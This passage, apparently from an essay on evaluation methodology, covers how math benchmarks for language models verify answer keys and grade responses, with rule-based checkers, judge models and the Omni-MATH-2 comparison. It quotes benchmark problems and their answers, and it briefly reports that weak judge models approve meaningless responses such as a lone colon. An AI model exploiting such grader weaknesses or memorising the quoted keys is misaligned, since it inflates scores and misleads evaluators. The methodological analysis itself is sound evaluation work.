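where both factors are even. There are twelve ways to write 2016 as a product of two even numbers, and only 28 × 72 gives a square, 2 × 72 = 144. Hence n = 50, and the count of 1 is now certain.

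A second method is most useful when it shares no steps with the first. EEFSUVA includes a limit from the opening problems of the *Trivium*, where no published solution could have caught a mistake. The solver has to find the limit, as x approaches 0, of

(sin tan x − tan sin x) / (arcsin arctan x − arctan arcsin x).

The laborious method is to expand everything in powers of x. All terms below x⁷ cancel, both differences begin with −x⁷/30, and the limit is 1. The other method is geometric. The numerator is the vertical gap between the curves y = sin tan x and y = tan sin x, and the denominator, which contains the inverse functions, is the horizontal gap between the same curves. Both curves pass through the origin at 45 degrees, where horizontal and vertical gaps become equal, so the ratio again tends to 1. An algebra slip in the seventh-order terms could not affect this second argument. Plugging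 in a small number can fail badly because the differences are too small for ordinary double-precision arithmetic to detect. At x = 0.001 each is about 3 × 10⁻²³, and the computer may report zero divided by zero.

### Expert review on other benchmarks

Other benchmarks have experts check the answers, but many of these experts read the solution instead of solving the problem. At least three experts reviewed each AMO-Bench problem "blind". They must have seen the solution, because An and colleagues asked them to judge whether it was correct, so "blind" presumably means that they didn't know who had written the problem.

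Such a review can catch a false step, but it is less likely to catch a misworded problem, because reviewers who have read the solution expect the meaning the author intended. Someone who solved the misworded Problem 35 literally, without seeing the solution, would have reached a different answer from the one in the key, which would have revealed the error before release.

*Riemann-Bench* (2026), a private set of very hard mathematics problems, requires two experts who have not seen the author's solution to each solve a problem from scratch and reach the right answer before confirming it. They also look for ambiguous or incomplete wording, and the builders revise or exclude any problem that fails. Every answer therefore has three derivations, including the author's. The rule leaves open what happens when an expert's first answer differs from the author's, and this affects how independent the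 derivations are. If the expert is told that the first answer is wrong and tries again, the author's answer influences the next attempt, and a shared mistake becomes more likely.

In the second round of First Proof, which has ten research problems, a single expert referee suggested by the problem's author read each human solution to check its clarity and correctness (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Mathematics journals also normally use one referee. An undetected error in a human solution does less harm in First Proof than in an answer key, because people read the models' proofs.

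Solving can also be voluntary. *Soohak* (2026), a research-level collection, bought 112 of its problems through a platform where contributors could see each other's questions but not the solutions. The organizers encouraged them to try the questions and comment on them, and several problems improved as a result. Voluntary solving costs almost nothing, but volunteers tend to choose questions that interest them, so a dull problem may get no second solver.

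Stump and colleagues had contributors write out full solutions to their own questions, with references. Contributors first entered a question with its answer, and wrote the solution after several models had attempted the question. Neither the models nor the other contributors saw the solutions, which were meant only to make contributors think through their own derivations. In several cases, contributors found a mistake this way and corrected their answer. EEFSUVA's solvers wrote outlines, which are quicker but let the writer skip the steps where such mistakes turn up. Writing full solutions did not catch every error in Leipzig, and later comparisons with models' answers exposed more.

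### What it costs

Few benchmark builders report separately what they spent on checking. AMO-Bench's fee for each accepted problem does not show how much went to reviewers. The Leipzig contributors worked without pay, and the host institute covered travel, accommodation and the cost of running the models. Khatibi and colleagues give neither hours nor costs.

As a rough guide, the IMO allows an hour and a half per problem on average. At that pace, two blind solvers would need 150 hours for fifty problems, plus time to investigate disagreements. Most contestants fail to solve all six problems in the time allowed, so a p of 0.9 at this level requires either exceptional solvers or more hours. Reading can also take a long time. Greiffenhagen's interviewees typically spent eight to ten hours refereeing a research paper, and one called fifty hours "not unusual".

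A builder who can't use two solvers on every problem should assign the second one to the hard problems. If q = 0.5 and each solver is right 99% of the time, about one in 20,000 of their matching answers is wrong, so a second solver would find few errors on easy problems. But rewritten problems need a blind solver even when they are easy.

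## Comparing answers with published solutions and settling disagreements

After writing down an answer, the blind solver opens the published solution. If the two answers differ, the solver has usually made the mistake, but contest organizers sometimes publish wrong answers, and a benchmark builder can miscopy a correct one.

### What goes wrong in published answers

Some solutions contain a false step. Education Week (1982) reported an example from the SAT, the American college entrance test. Circle A rolls around circle B, whose radius is three times as large, and test takers had to find how many revolutions A makes before its center returns to its starting point. The test writers intended the answer to be 3, because B's circumference is three times A's. That would be right if A rolled along a straight line of that length. But if A has radius r, its center travels 8πr around a circle of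 radius 4r, and A turns once for every 2πr its center travels. A therefore makes 4 revolutions, which was not among the five choices.

An answer key is incomplete if its writer missed a case. In Mu Alpha Theta's *Test Errata* (2013), corrections to an American honor society's national contest, one problem has two accepted answers, 1358 and 686. For another problem, a second list of ten numbers is "also acceptable". The errata don't include reasons, but the problem writers probably overlooked a solution or a second way to read the question. A benchmark that used only the original answers would mark the other accepted answers wrong.

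A correction can also replace a numerical answer with a non-numerical one. One of the seven changes in *January Statewide 2022 Errata* (2022), from FAMAT, the society's Florida branch, replaces the answer to a calculus problem with infinity, "no maximum" or similar. If the old answer was a number, the problem would have passed a numerical-answer filter only because the key was wrong.

A misprint can make a published answer wrong even when the mathematics is right. The Indian Olympiad Qualifier in Mathematics (IOQM), the first round of India's olympiad program, has whole-number answers from 00 to 99, according to the preparation site ioqm.in. In 2025 the provisional key gave 61 for a problem whose answer is 26. *Indian Olympiad Qualifier in Mathematics Answer Key* (2025), the final key from the Homi Bhabha Centre for Science Education, attributes the error to a typo. Of the 2,746 challenges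 that contestants submitted, 1,740 concerned this answer, and many pointed out that 61 was impossible.

The misprint may be in the question instead. HBCSE's *IOQM Part A Final Answer Key* (2022) has two asterisks in place of an answer to Question 9, because the statement had a misprint and the organizers gave everyone the marks. In September 2026, editing removed the words "sum of the digits" from another IOQM question. Shrivastava (2026) reports in *IOQM Answer Key and Paper Solution 2026 (Out), Download PDF* that the correct answer to the printed question is 300, which does not fit the two-digit answer format. The intended answer was presumably 3. Everyone again received full marks.

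Sometimes the question and the answer are both sound but belong to different versions. The Math League's *5th Grade Contest Correction* told teachers that "90" in Question 20 should be "100", and that the solution sheet was already correct. Someone who scans an uncorrected paper and its solution sheet gets a problem and an answer that don't match.

Translation and scanning introduce errors. Russian schoolbooks start the natural numbers at 1 and French ones at 0, so a literal translation can change a count by one. Text copied from a PDF often loses its superscripts, which turns 2^(2^x) + 1 into 22x + 1. In these cases the published solution is correct and only the benchmark's copy is wrong, so rechecking the solution won't help.

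Official corrections can take weeks. HBCSE issued the final 2025 key on October 2, 25 days after the exam. Under the HMMT (2025) tournament brochure, students who think an answer in the key is wrong can appeal until a deadline announced on the day. A builder who tests models within days of a contest may therefore be using a provisional key and need to regrade the responses once the organizers rule on the appeals.

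The number of complaints is a poor guide to the number of errors. Contestants submitted 736 challenges to the 2024 IOQM answer key, and the committee changed nothing, according to the copy of its notice in ioqm.in's *IOQM-Indian Olympiad Qualifier in Mathematics Course* (2024). IIM Indore's *IPMAT24 Answer Key Post Objection Window* (2024) reports that experts rejected all nine objections to the multiple-choice mathematics questions in the Indian business school's entrance test, but that a separate review found a question with four options, none of them correct.

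### Counting sources

Chen and colleagues rely on the jury for answers to the 236 shortlist problems in RIMO, the set of rewritten IMO problems. For the 99 problems from contest papers, they consult three community sources: the AoPS wiki, solution videos on YouTube, and transcripts they call ParSe. They accept a problem only if at least two sources give exactly the same answer. They also write that they adjudicate any disagreement manually and usually exclude the problem. The two statements conflict when only two sources agree.

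The choice between the two readings matters if the sources copy one another. AoPS users write the wiki, and somebody who makes a solution video may well have read the forum first. Suppose each source that works independently is wrong 5% of the time, and two such sources that are both wrong give the same answer in one case out of five. The table shows what share of the accepted answers would be wrong and what share of all problems would need adjudication:

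| | Two matching answers are enough | All three must match |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent sources | 0.15% wrong, 0.6% to adjudicate | under 0.01% wrong, 14% to adjudicate |
| One source copies another | 5% wrong, none to adjudicate | 0.06% wrong, 10% to adjudicate |

If two of the three sources are enough to accept an answer, and one of them copied another, those two always agree and the third makes no difference. About five of the 99 contest answers would then be wrong. Requiring all three to agree still works, but one problem in ten then needs adjudication.

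Chen and colleagues do not report a test of independence or the number of disagreements, but the shortlist problems would make a good test. These problems have official solutions, so a builder can check each community source's answers against them. If two sources each miss 12 of the 236 problems and their errors are independent, they should both be wrong on fewer than one problem on average. If they are both wrong on six, their agreement is much weaker evidence of a correct answer than the rule assumes.

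Such a result does not prove copying, since two people can independently make the same mistake on a hard problem. Comparing the text of the two solutions often settles whether one was copied. If they share unusual notation, the order of cases and a misprint, they almost certainly have a common origin.

For many contest problems, the year's shortlist booklet is a better source. Where it survives, it also contains official solutions to the six problems chosen for the contest.

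### Extracting answers from forum posts

Mahdavi and colleagues built the LiveAoPSBench test from the AoPS forum, using language models to collect the answers. A small model filters out topics whose first post doesn't contain a mathematical question. This step removed 598,375 of the 1,076,712 topics in the full collection. A larger model then extracts the solutions from the whole discussion.

Two more models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, each rewrite the posted solution step by step and put the final answer in a box. A program compares the two boxed answers, using SymPy for algebraic expressions, and removes the problem if they differ. The paper's version of the test has 3,863 questions from January to August 2024.

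When a model rewrites posted solutions, it fills gaps in them. In one example, a user solves an equation with 2^(2^x) + 1 on one side by showing that x is at most 2 and then stating the solution. The model's version also checks x = 0, 1 and 2. The posted answer is right in this case, but a model can expand a wrong solution just as neatly.

The comparison therefore tests whether two models extract the same answer from a post, not whether that answer is correct. If the user missed a case and both models copy the answer accurately, they agree on a wrong answer. Comparing different users' answers would be more informative, but most questions have only one answer (about 24% have two and 8% have three), and later posters have usually seen the earlier ones.

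Ten graduate students checked 386 questions, a random tenth of the test, with two students for each question. They marked 88% of the answers correct and 8% incorrect. They judged that the other 4% of questions had no definite answer, for example because the question was about an abstract concept and the post only gave an example. At these rates, the whole test would have about 310 wrong answers and 150 questions that should not have been included.

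The true error rate could be lower than 12%. The students agreed with each other only 91% of the time, so if they erred independently, each was wrong on about 5% of the questions. If they were equally likely to misjudge good and bad items, correcting for their mistakes lowers the share of bad items to about 8%. The true rate could also be higher, because the students referred to the original post when judging each answer, and people who read a solution tend to miss its errors.

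Mahdavi and colleagues also report that LiveAoPSBench ranks models almost exactly as OlympiadBench does, with a rank correlation of 0.99. This is weak evidence that the answer key is correct, because a wrong answer in the key lowers the score of every model that solves the problem. Several hundred wrong answers can lower all the scores and leave the ranking nearly unchanged.

### When the answer is right and the solution is wrong

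An independent answer that matches the published one does not prove that the published argument is sound. One problem in EEFSUVA is to find the greatest n that leaves an odd remainder when divided by every square between 2 and n/2. The solution that Khatibi and colleagues print ends with the false sum 338 + 137 = 505, but 505 is the correct answer.

A separate derivation confirms this without the published bound of 576. Since n is greater than 10, one of the squares is 4, and an odd remainder on division by 4 means that n is odd. The other even squares then leave odd remainders automatically. That leaves the odd squares. If s is an odd square with 3s ≤ n < 4s, it goes into n three times and leaves n − 3s, which is even because n and 3s are both odd. Since s is at most n/3, it is one of the squares that the problem covers. Each odd square therefore rules out a whole range of values:

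| Odd square s | Values of n ruled out, from 3s to 4s − 1 |
|---|---|
| 121 | 363 to 483 |
| 169 | 507 to 675 |
| 225 | 675 to 899 |
| 289 | 867 to 1,155 |
| 361 | 1,083 to 1,443 |

From 169 onward, the ranges leave no gaps. For consecutive odd numbers t and t + 2, the next range begins in time if 3(t + 2)² ≤ 4t², which means that (t + 2)/t is at most 2/√3, or about 1.1547. For 13 and 15 the ratio is 1.1538, just small enough, and it shrinks as t grows. Every n from 507 up is therefore impossible. So is 506, which is even, and 505 is the largest candidate left. It passes every test:

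| Odd square | 9 | 25 | 49 | 81 | 121 | 169 | 225 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of 505 | 1 | 5 | 15 | 19 | 21 | 167 | 55 |

The printed 137 should be 167, the remainder for 169. Only one digit is wrong, so the cause may be a scanning or typing error rather than bad mathematics, although 137 appears twice and the same error would have to occur both times. The last line also gives n < 505 instead of n ≤ 505, which, taken literally, excludes the answer.

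Someone who trusted the 137 and corrected only the sum would put 475 in the answer key, which is wrong because 475 leaves an even remainder, 112, when divided by 121. A builder who compares only final answers sees 505 twice and has no reason to look further. That comparison is enough for scoring final answers, but the error could cause trouble if somebody later used the solution to grade proofs or to make a version with different numbers.

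### Settling a disagreement

When the blind answer and the published one differ, the builder can start with the cheapest checks.

1. Recheck the transcription. Compare the benchmark's statement and answer with an image of the original page, including exponents and signs. Then look for a later correction by the organizers. This takes minutes and would catch both the 61 in the Indian key and the "90" in the Math League paper.
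2. Recheck the statement. Decide whether the wording allows exactly one answer and whether the object it describes exists.
3. Re-solve the problem. Give the statement to a new solver who has seen neither answer.
4. Adjudicate or drop. A person who did not produce either answer compares the written arguments and finds the step that makes one of them fail. If nobody can find it within the time available, the problem goes.

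The second step often explains why two competent people disagree. In an undated notice, HBCSE discounted three questions from an exam: one for a typographical error, one for ambiguous wording, and one that "had a logical answer but the configuration cannot occur". When the configuration is impossible, both solvers may still agree on an answer, as most contestants did for the impossible quadrilateral in Chen's practice exam.

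Degenerate cases are harder to judge. In the 2025 IOQM, 430 challenges concerned a geometry problem in which four points C, D, M and N lie on a circle. If C and N are the same point, the condition involves only three points, which always lie on a circle unless they are in a straight line, and the problem has a different, easier answer. The committee rejected the challenges, reasoning that a case that makes a stated condition empty is not a valid case of the same problem, and that a student who had considered every possibility would have preferred the answer for distinct points.

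That ruling is reasonable for an exam, where the organizers can't change the question afterward, but a benchmark builder can add that the points are distinct. The 2024 committee faced a similar complaint about a problem that omitted the condition that m and n were integers. It replied that nobody could have been confused, because no other interpretation gave a finite number of answers. A benchmark builder could still remove the doubt by adding one word.

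In the fourth step, the adjudicator should explain both why the winning answer is right and why the losing one is wrong. For the rolling circle, this means showing why the answer is 4 and pointing out that the calculation that gives 3 treats a curved path as a straight one. If both arguments seem correct, the problem statement probably has two readings, and the problem returns to the second step.

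The number of people who support an answer does not show whether it is correct. Both groups of Indian contestants were large, but the 1,740 challenges were right and the 430 failed. Keeping a record of each dispute, with both answers and the reason for the decision, is also useful because later readers who reach the rejected answer will raise the same objection.

Contest organizers sometimes accept two answers to a disputed problem or give everyone the marks. In a benchmark, accepting a second answer is right only if the problem's wording allows it; otherwise, it gives credit for a mistake. Giving every model the point doesn't help compare them and slightly narrows the differences between their scores, so removing the problem is better.

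### What dropping problems does to difficulty

Dropping every disputed problem without adjudication removes many good problems for each bad one, because most disputes come from a mistake by the blind solver. It also removes hard problems disproportionately, since solvers make more mistakes on them.

Suppose a benchmark has 60 easy problems and 40 hard ones, and the builder drops one easy problem and eight hard ones after disagreements. A model that solves 95% of the easy problems and 40% of the hard ones scores 73.0% on the full set but 75.7% on the remaining 91 problems. A stronger model that solves 99% of the easy problems and 80% of the hard ones rises from 91.4% to 92.3%, so the gap between them shrinks from 18 points to under 17. The real effect is probably larger, because disputed problems tend to be the hardest of the hard ones.

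Mu Alpha Theta's errata give some evidence of this pattern. The organizers threw out 14 questions, all numbered 11 or later in tests that mostly run to 30. If position made no difference, the chance that all 14 would come that late would be (2/3)¹⁴, or about 0.3%. Authors usually put harder questions later, so the organizers threw out difficult questions more often than easy ones. Three of the 14 came from the same test, however, so the evidence is weaker than the calculation suggests. The questions that the organizers kept with a corrected answer include several early ones, such as Question 2 and Question 3.

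RIMO usually excluded disputed contest problems, which may have had the same effect. LiveAoPSBench may have had it too, because it automatically removed posts that two models rewrote differently, and models have more chances to differ when they rewrite a long or subtle solution.

A builder with limited time should therefore spend it settling the hard disputes and drop only the problems that remain unresolved. If a problem must be dropped, one from the same position in another year's contest is a better replacement than whichever problem is easiest to verify. Publishing the number of problems dropped at each difficulty level lets readers see how much easier the set has become.

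## Grading a model's answer against the key

Scores will be wrong, even with a perfect answer key, if the grading program misreads the model's answer. Grading takes four steps. The evaluator tells the model how to present its answer. A program then extracts the answer from the response, converts it and the key to a common notation (normalization), and compares the two.

### Extracting and normalizing the answer

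Most evaluators ask the model to put its final answer in the LaTeX command \boxed so that the grading program can find it. The prompt on the *IMO-AnswerBench* page of EvalScope, a model-testing toolkit, ends with this instruction.

A badly chosen answer format can distort scores. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, used to require the words "Final answer is", then the answer, then "I hope it is correct." Many models boxed their answers instead, and the grading program could not find them. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes the switch to Math-Verify, an open-source library that extracts, parses and compares mathematical answers. Hugging Face re-evaluated 3,751 models on 1,324 hard problems from MATH, and the average model got credit for 61 more problems, or 4.66 points. DeepSeek's models, which usually box their answers, almost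 tripled their scores.

Sometimes a response hits a length limit before it gives an answer. Balunovic and colleagues built an interface that flags suspiciously short responses, parsing errors, and correct answers that appear in the reasoning but that the program failed to extract. If a model's responses often break off early, they consider running it again through another provider. They do this because one misread answer changes the score a lot when a contest has only 30 or 40 problems.

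Normalization removes differences that don't matter, such as spaces, dollar signs and the spelling of a fraction. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured how well four common checkers do this. Xin took 4,990 answers, rewrote them in ways that cannot change their value, and counted how many rewrites each checker accepted as equal to the original:

| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted |
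|---|---|
| String normalizer used for DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% |
| Cascade: string, then number, then SymPy | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% |

Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures of Math-Verify's LaTeX setting, which could accept an expression but reject it when a period followed. The cascade never rejected an equivalent answer it could parse, but it crashed or stopped without a result on the 12.7% it couldn't parse.

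These rates describe the checkers rather than how much they distort benchmark scores, because real models add stray periods and line breaks less often than Xin did. A paper has to report its checker's settings as well as the checker's name, because the two Math-Verify settings disagreed on half of the pairs.

### Exact string match

The simplest way to grade an answer is to check whether it exactly matches the key as a string. RIMO, the set of rewritten IMO problems, uses this method. If the key is 1009 and the model's box contains 1009, the answer counts as correct.

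With whole numbers this method hardly ever accepts a wrong answer. One exception occurs when normalization removes the units, so that an answer of 15 radians matches a key of 15 degrees. Luong and colleagues prevent this by adding "in degrees" to the question.

Wrong rejections are more common. Without normalization, string matching rejects 1,009 if the key is 1009, and 5 if the contest printed its key as 05. The method quickly becomes unreliable beyond whole numbers, because the same number can be written as different strings, such as √2/2 and 1/√2. Xin's string normalizer, the best of the four overall, still rejected 35% of the rewrites that involved square roots and 25% of those that swapped fractions and decimals.

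### Symbolic equivalence

A symbolic checker converts both answers to algebraic expressions, subtracts one from the other and simplifies. If the result is zero, the answers are equal. An HMMT problem about water in a cone has the key 1/2 + √93/6, and GPT-5 answered (3 + √93)/6. The strings don't match, but SymPy can reduce the difference to zero.

The method fails when the program cannot parse an answer or doesn't simplify far enough. In an example from *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), the key is −4ni, with the imaginary unit i in upright type, and SymPy did not recognize −4in as the same number. In an example from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), the answer is a list of ten integers. The model found all ten but put five in one box and five in another, and Math-Verify rejected the answer.

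Formulas with variables are particularly hard to grade because two equal formulas can look very different. In AMO-Bench, An and colleagues substitute several sets of numbers for the variables and compare the results. This is quick and reliable if they try enough values, but testing a single value can make different formulas appear equal. For example, 2n − 1 and n + 24 are equal only at n = 25.

Symbolic checkers accept wrong answers mainly through rounding. Math-Verify treats 0.333333 as equal to 1/3, which is fair to a model that answers in decimals. But a model that finds 0.4472 by numerical search can get credit for √5/5 without finding the exact value. AMO-Bench requires decimals to be accurate to at least four places, which 0.4472 satisfies.

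Tolerance is more dangerous with large integers. Xin's cascade accepts any number within 0.01% of the key. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the key was below 10,000, and accepted every one when the key was 10,000 or more. Larger errors can also pass. In AMO-Bench's problem about the smallest sum of 2,024 numbers, the key is about 1.38 billion, so the cascade would accept an answer that was off by up to about 138,000. That includes the most tempting wrong answer, which is 506 too high. AMO-Bench uses Math-Verify, which rejected all of Xin's off-by-one answers.

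Parsing errors can also produce false matches. The old leaderboard program parsed the plane's equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as the number 0. If it parsed the key the same way, any other plane written in that form would have counted as correct.

### Running code that returns the answer

FrontierMath avoids most parsing because the model submits a Python function instead of a written answer. Epoch AI requires a function that takes no input, prints nothing and contains no comments. For the AMO-Bench sum, a model could submit a function that adds (2j − 1)·2j for j from 1 to 1012 and returns the total. The grading program runs the function and compares the result with the key.

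A correct solution can still fail for programming reasons. The function may take longer than the 30 seconds allowed or return the wrong type. Division is a common cause of type errors, because Python's `/` operator turns an integer into a floating-point number, which keeps only about 16 digits. A model that divides by 2 at the end of a calculation can lose the last digits of a 20-digit answer. Models can run code before they submit, so a model that tests its function can catch these errors.

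The grader should rarely accept a wrong answer, because it compares exact objects. The remaining risks are a bug in the comparison and an error in the key. Epoch AI had to correct many of its math problems in 2026.

### Asking a judge model

A judge model receives the problem, the key and the response, and decides whether the final answer matches the key. It can handle answers that no parser covers. For example, if the key is (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞), a judge can accept "all real numbers except −4".

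Luong and colleagues built such a grader for IMO-AnswerBench by prompting Gemini 2.5 Pro. They instructed it to ignore the reasoning, to try to prove that the two answers are equal before rejecting one, and to reject any response without a clear final answer. They then compared the grader's verdicts with human grades on 800 responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. The grader agreed with the human grades 98.9% of the time. It wrongly rejected 8 of 525 correct answers (1.5%) and wrongly accepted 1 of 275 incorrect ones (0.4%). The rate of wrong acceptances is imprecise because it rests on a single case, and the true rate could be as high as 2%.

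AMO-Bench uses Math-Verify to grade the 39 problems whose answers are numbers, sets or formulas, and o4-mini as a judge for the other 11, whose answers need a description. In one of these 11, the task is to find the smallest possible sum of squares of n numbers under two conditions. The answer is 12 for n = 3 and 6n²/5 for n ≥ 4. A response that gives only the formula is wrong, because the formula yields 10.8 for n = 3, and the judge has to detect the missing case. The judge grades each response five times, and the majority vote determines the final grade.

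An and colleagues checked 1,000 responses from ten models by hand and found the automatic grade correct for 99.2%. They do not give separate figures for the two methods. Eight errors in a thousand is a good result, but the errors may cluster on particular problems. A model tends to write its answer to a given problem in the same style each time, so a grading error on one attempt may recur on all 32, and averaging over the attempts doesn't remove it.

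Weaker judges can approve responses that contain no answer. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of automatic graders, report that some judges approve a response consisting only of a colon. On average, Llama-3-70B wrongly approved short, meaningless openers like this 81% of the time, and GPT-4o 15%. These are old models, and benchmark answers are unlikely to be deliberate attacks, but a response that breaks off early can look much the same. It is therefore safer for a program to reject empty answers before they reach the judge.

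### Omni-MATH under two judges

*Omni-MATH* provides the best evidence of how much the judge matters. For this benchmark, Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) collected 4,428 contest problems, 3,242 from contest pages and the rest from the AoPS wiki and forum. They found the answers too varied to grade with fixed rules, so they used GPT-4o as the judge, which agreed with people 98% of the time. They also trained a small, cheap judge, Omni-Judge, on about 17,600 of GPT-4o's verdicts. It agreed with GPT-4o on 91% of answers and with people on 86%.

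Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, revised the collection and released it in January 2026 as Omni-MATH-2. A mathematician read every problem statement twice. The team edited 647 statements (14.6%), repairing LaTeX and restoring missing information, and tagged 247 problems (5.6%) as unsuitable for this kind of grading:

| Tag | Problems | Why the grading fails |
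|---|---|---|
| Proof | 115 | The key contains only a phrase such as "Yes, proven" |
| Estimation | 54 | The contest rewarded close guesses, but the judge wants the exact number |
| Image | 61 | The problem came with a figure, which is usually missing |
| Should delete | 25 | The entry is empty, a duplicate or otherwise unusable |

Grading against the key can penalize good answers when a problem is missing information or calls for an estimate. In 28 of the 61 image problems, GPT-5 replied that it could not solve the problem without the missing information. GPT-5 mini, acting as judge, marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. One estimation problem asks how many "almost-square" numbers there are up to a million. GPT-5's estimate of 143,498 would have earned 18.44 of 20 points in the contest, but the exact count is 130,348, and the judge gave the estimate no credit.

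One of the problems to delete asks for the smallest positive integer that appears in no problem statement at the November 2023 HMMT. Nobody could solve it without the question papers, yet GPT-5 correctly answered 22. Ballon and colleagues see this as a sign of possible contamination.

They then gave the remaining 4,181 problems to five models and had both Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini grade the same answers. All five models date from 2025 and have stronger successors:

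| Model | Graded by Omni-Judge | Graded by GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro ranked third when Omni-Judge graded the answers and first when GPT-5 mini did. The choice of judge had the largest effect on the hardest quarter of the problems, where Omni-Judge scored Gemini 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did but scored Kimi almost 4 points higher.

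Judges can also give similar totals while disagreeing on many individual answers. Their scores for GPT-5 differ by only one point, or about 44 problems, but the judges disagreed on 338 of its answers. GPT-5 mini must therefore have accepted about 191 answers that Omni-Judge rejected, and rejected about 147 that Omni-Judge accepted. The disagreements mostly cancel out in GPT-5's totals, but not in Gemini's.

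Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 disagreements. Fourteen came from faults in the dataset. Among the other 86, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the cases the mathematicians could decide, usually because it treated equal answers as different. It even rejected (3 + √93)/6 for the cone problem, which any symbolic checker should accept. The 96.4% covers only disagreements, and implies an error rate of at least 7% across all of GPT-5's answers. The rate would be higher if both judges were wrong on any of the same answers.

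A harder example asks for the smallest possible value of a sum over permutations of 1, …, n. The key gives the answer as another sum, with terms min(n + 1 − i, 2^(i−1)) or min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) depending on how one reads the typesetting, and GPT-5 gave n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. Ballon and colleagues verified that the second version of the sum equals GPT-5's formula, and small cases agree:

| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
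|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 14 |
| n(n + 1)/3, rounded up | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 14 |

Omni-Judge rejected the formula because the key contained no rounding. Substituting numbers for n, as AMO-Bench does, would have avoided the mistake.

Of the 14 faults in the dataset, 11 were wrong or incomplete answers in the key and three were badly posed problems. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), but (9, 2) also works, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 described the full, infinite set of solutions. GPT-5 mini, which was instructed to trust the key, marked the answer wrong, while Omni-Judge accepted it after misreading the comparison. So a more accurate judge can still mark a correct answer wrong when the key is bad, and may apply the key more strictly.

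Ballon and colleagues did not check the reference answers systematically. They found these 11 only because the judges disagreed. When the key is wrong and both judges follow it, they agree, so nobody looks at the problem.

### Rules and judges compared

Graders can be compared by precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, the share of correct answers that the grader accepts. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three rule-based checkers, including Math-Verify, on responses to problems from four training datasets. GPT-4o supplied the reference labels, which closely matched human judgments on a sample of 1,000. The checkers had a precision above 99% but an average recall of 86%, which fell to 78% on the most difficult dataset.

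Recall was also lower for stronger models. Huang and colleagues explain that only these models solve the complex problems whose answers are hard to match. The best models may therefore lose the most points under a rule-based checker.

*General-Reasoner* (2025) reports a much wider gap. Among 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash considered correct, a checker based on Math-Verify accepted 22.2% and a trained judge model accepted 78.7%. The questions covered many subjects besides mathematics, and lists and text answers caused most of the problems. Because the reference judgments came from a model, some answers the Math-Verify checker rejected may have been wrong.

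Judge models can be less accurate than rule-based checkers on easier problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A judge model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

To see what such rates do to a score, let t be the share of problems a model really answers correctly, a the rate of wrong rejections and b the rate of wrong acceptances. The measured score is

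t(1 − a) + (1 − t)b.

| True score | MATH-500 rules | MATH-500 judge | IMO-AnswerBench judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.9% | 43.6% | 20.0% |
| 60% | 53.8% | 63.7% | 59.2% |
| 97% | 86.9% | 82.3% | 95.5% |

The poor judge more than doubles the weak model's score and lowers the strong model's by 15 points. The rates come from different sets of answers, so the table only illustrates the size of the effect.

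A common solution is to apply rules first and send a judge only the answers they reject. Huang and colleagues found that this raised recall by about three points and kept precision above 98%. If the rules wrongly reject 14% of correct answers and the judge wrongly rejects 1.5% of those, about 0.2% of correct answers are lost, provided the errors are independent. The judge doesn't check answers that the rules accept, however, so it can't correct an off-by-one answer accepted by mistake.

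Two recent benchmarks check answers with SymPy and then with language models. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) takes a majority vote of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, while *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) uses Claude Opus 5, which also sees the reference solution. For training, *CWM* (2025) accepts an answer if either of two rule-based checkers does. Adding more model judges to a vote helps less than one might expect. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges make such similar mistakes that they are worth about two independent ones.

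In 2025, the MathArena group graded answers with a custom rule-based SymPy parser, used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a second check, and inspected every disagreement by hand. Dekoninck and colleagues report that as problems got harder, the parser became brittle and needed more and more manual work. In August 2026, the group replaced it with a judge model, which proved almost error-free on earlier responses.

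### Whole numbers or richer answers

Whole-number answers make nearly all of this unnecessary, since a string comparison after light normalization is enough. But requiring them narrows the choice of problems or means rewriting some. AMO-Bench would lose at least the 11 problems with descriptive answers, more than a fifth of the set.

Good rewriting can keep a problem difficult. RIMO turned the shortlist problem about a table of rounded fractions into an easy question with a wrong key. IMO-AnswerBench contains a better version, which EvalScope prints as its sample. It asks for all N for which the sum of the table is (N³ − N² + 2)/4. This is 1/2 more than N²(N − 1)/4, so N + 1 must divide ij for exactly one cell (i, j). If N + 1 = ab with a and b different and both greater than 1, the cells (a, b) and (b, a) both qualify. N + 1 must therefore be the square of a prime p. Then (p − 1)² cells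 qualify, so p = 2 and N = 3. The answer is a single integer, yet a full solution has to deal with every N, although a model can find 3 by trying small cases and stop there.

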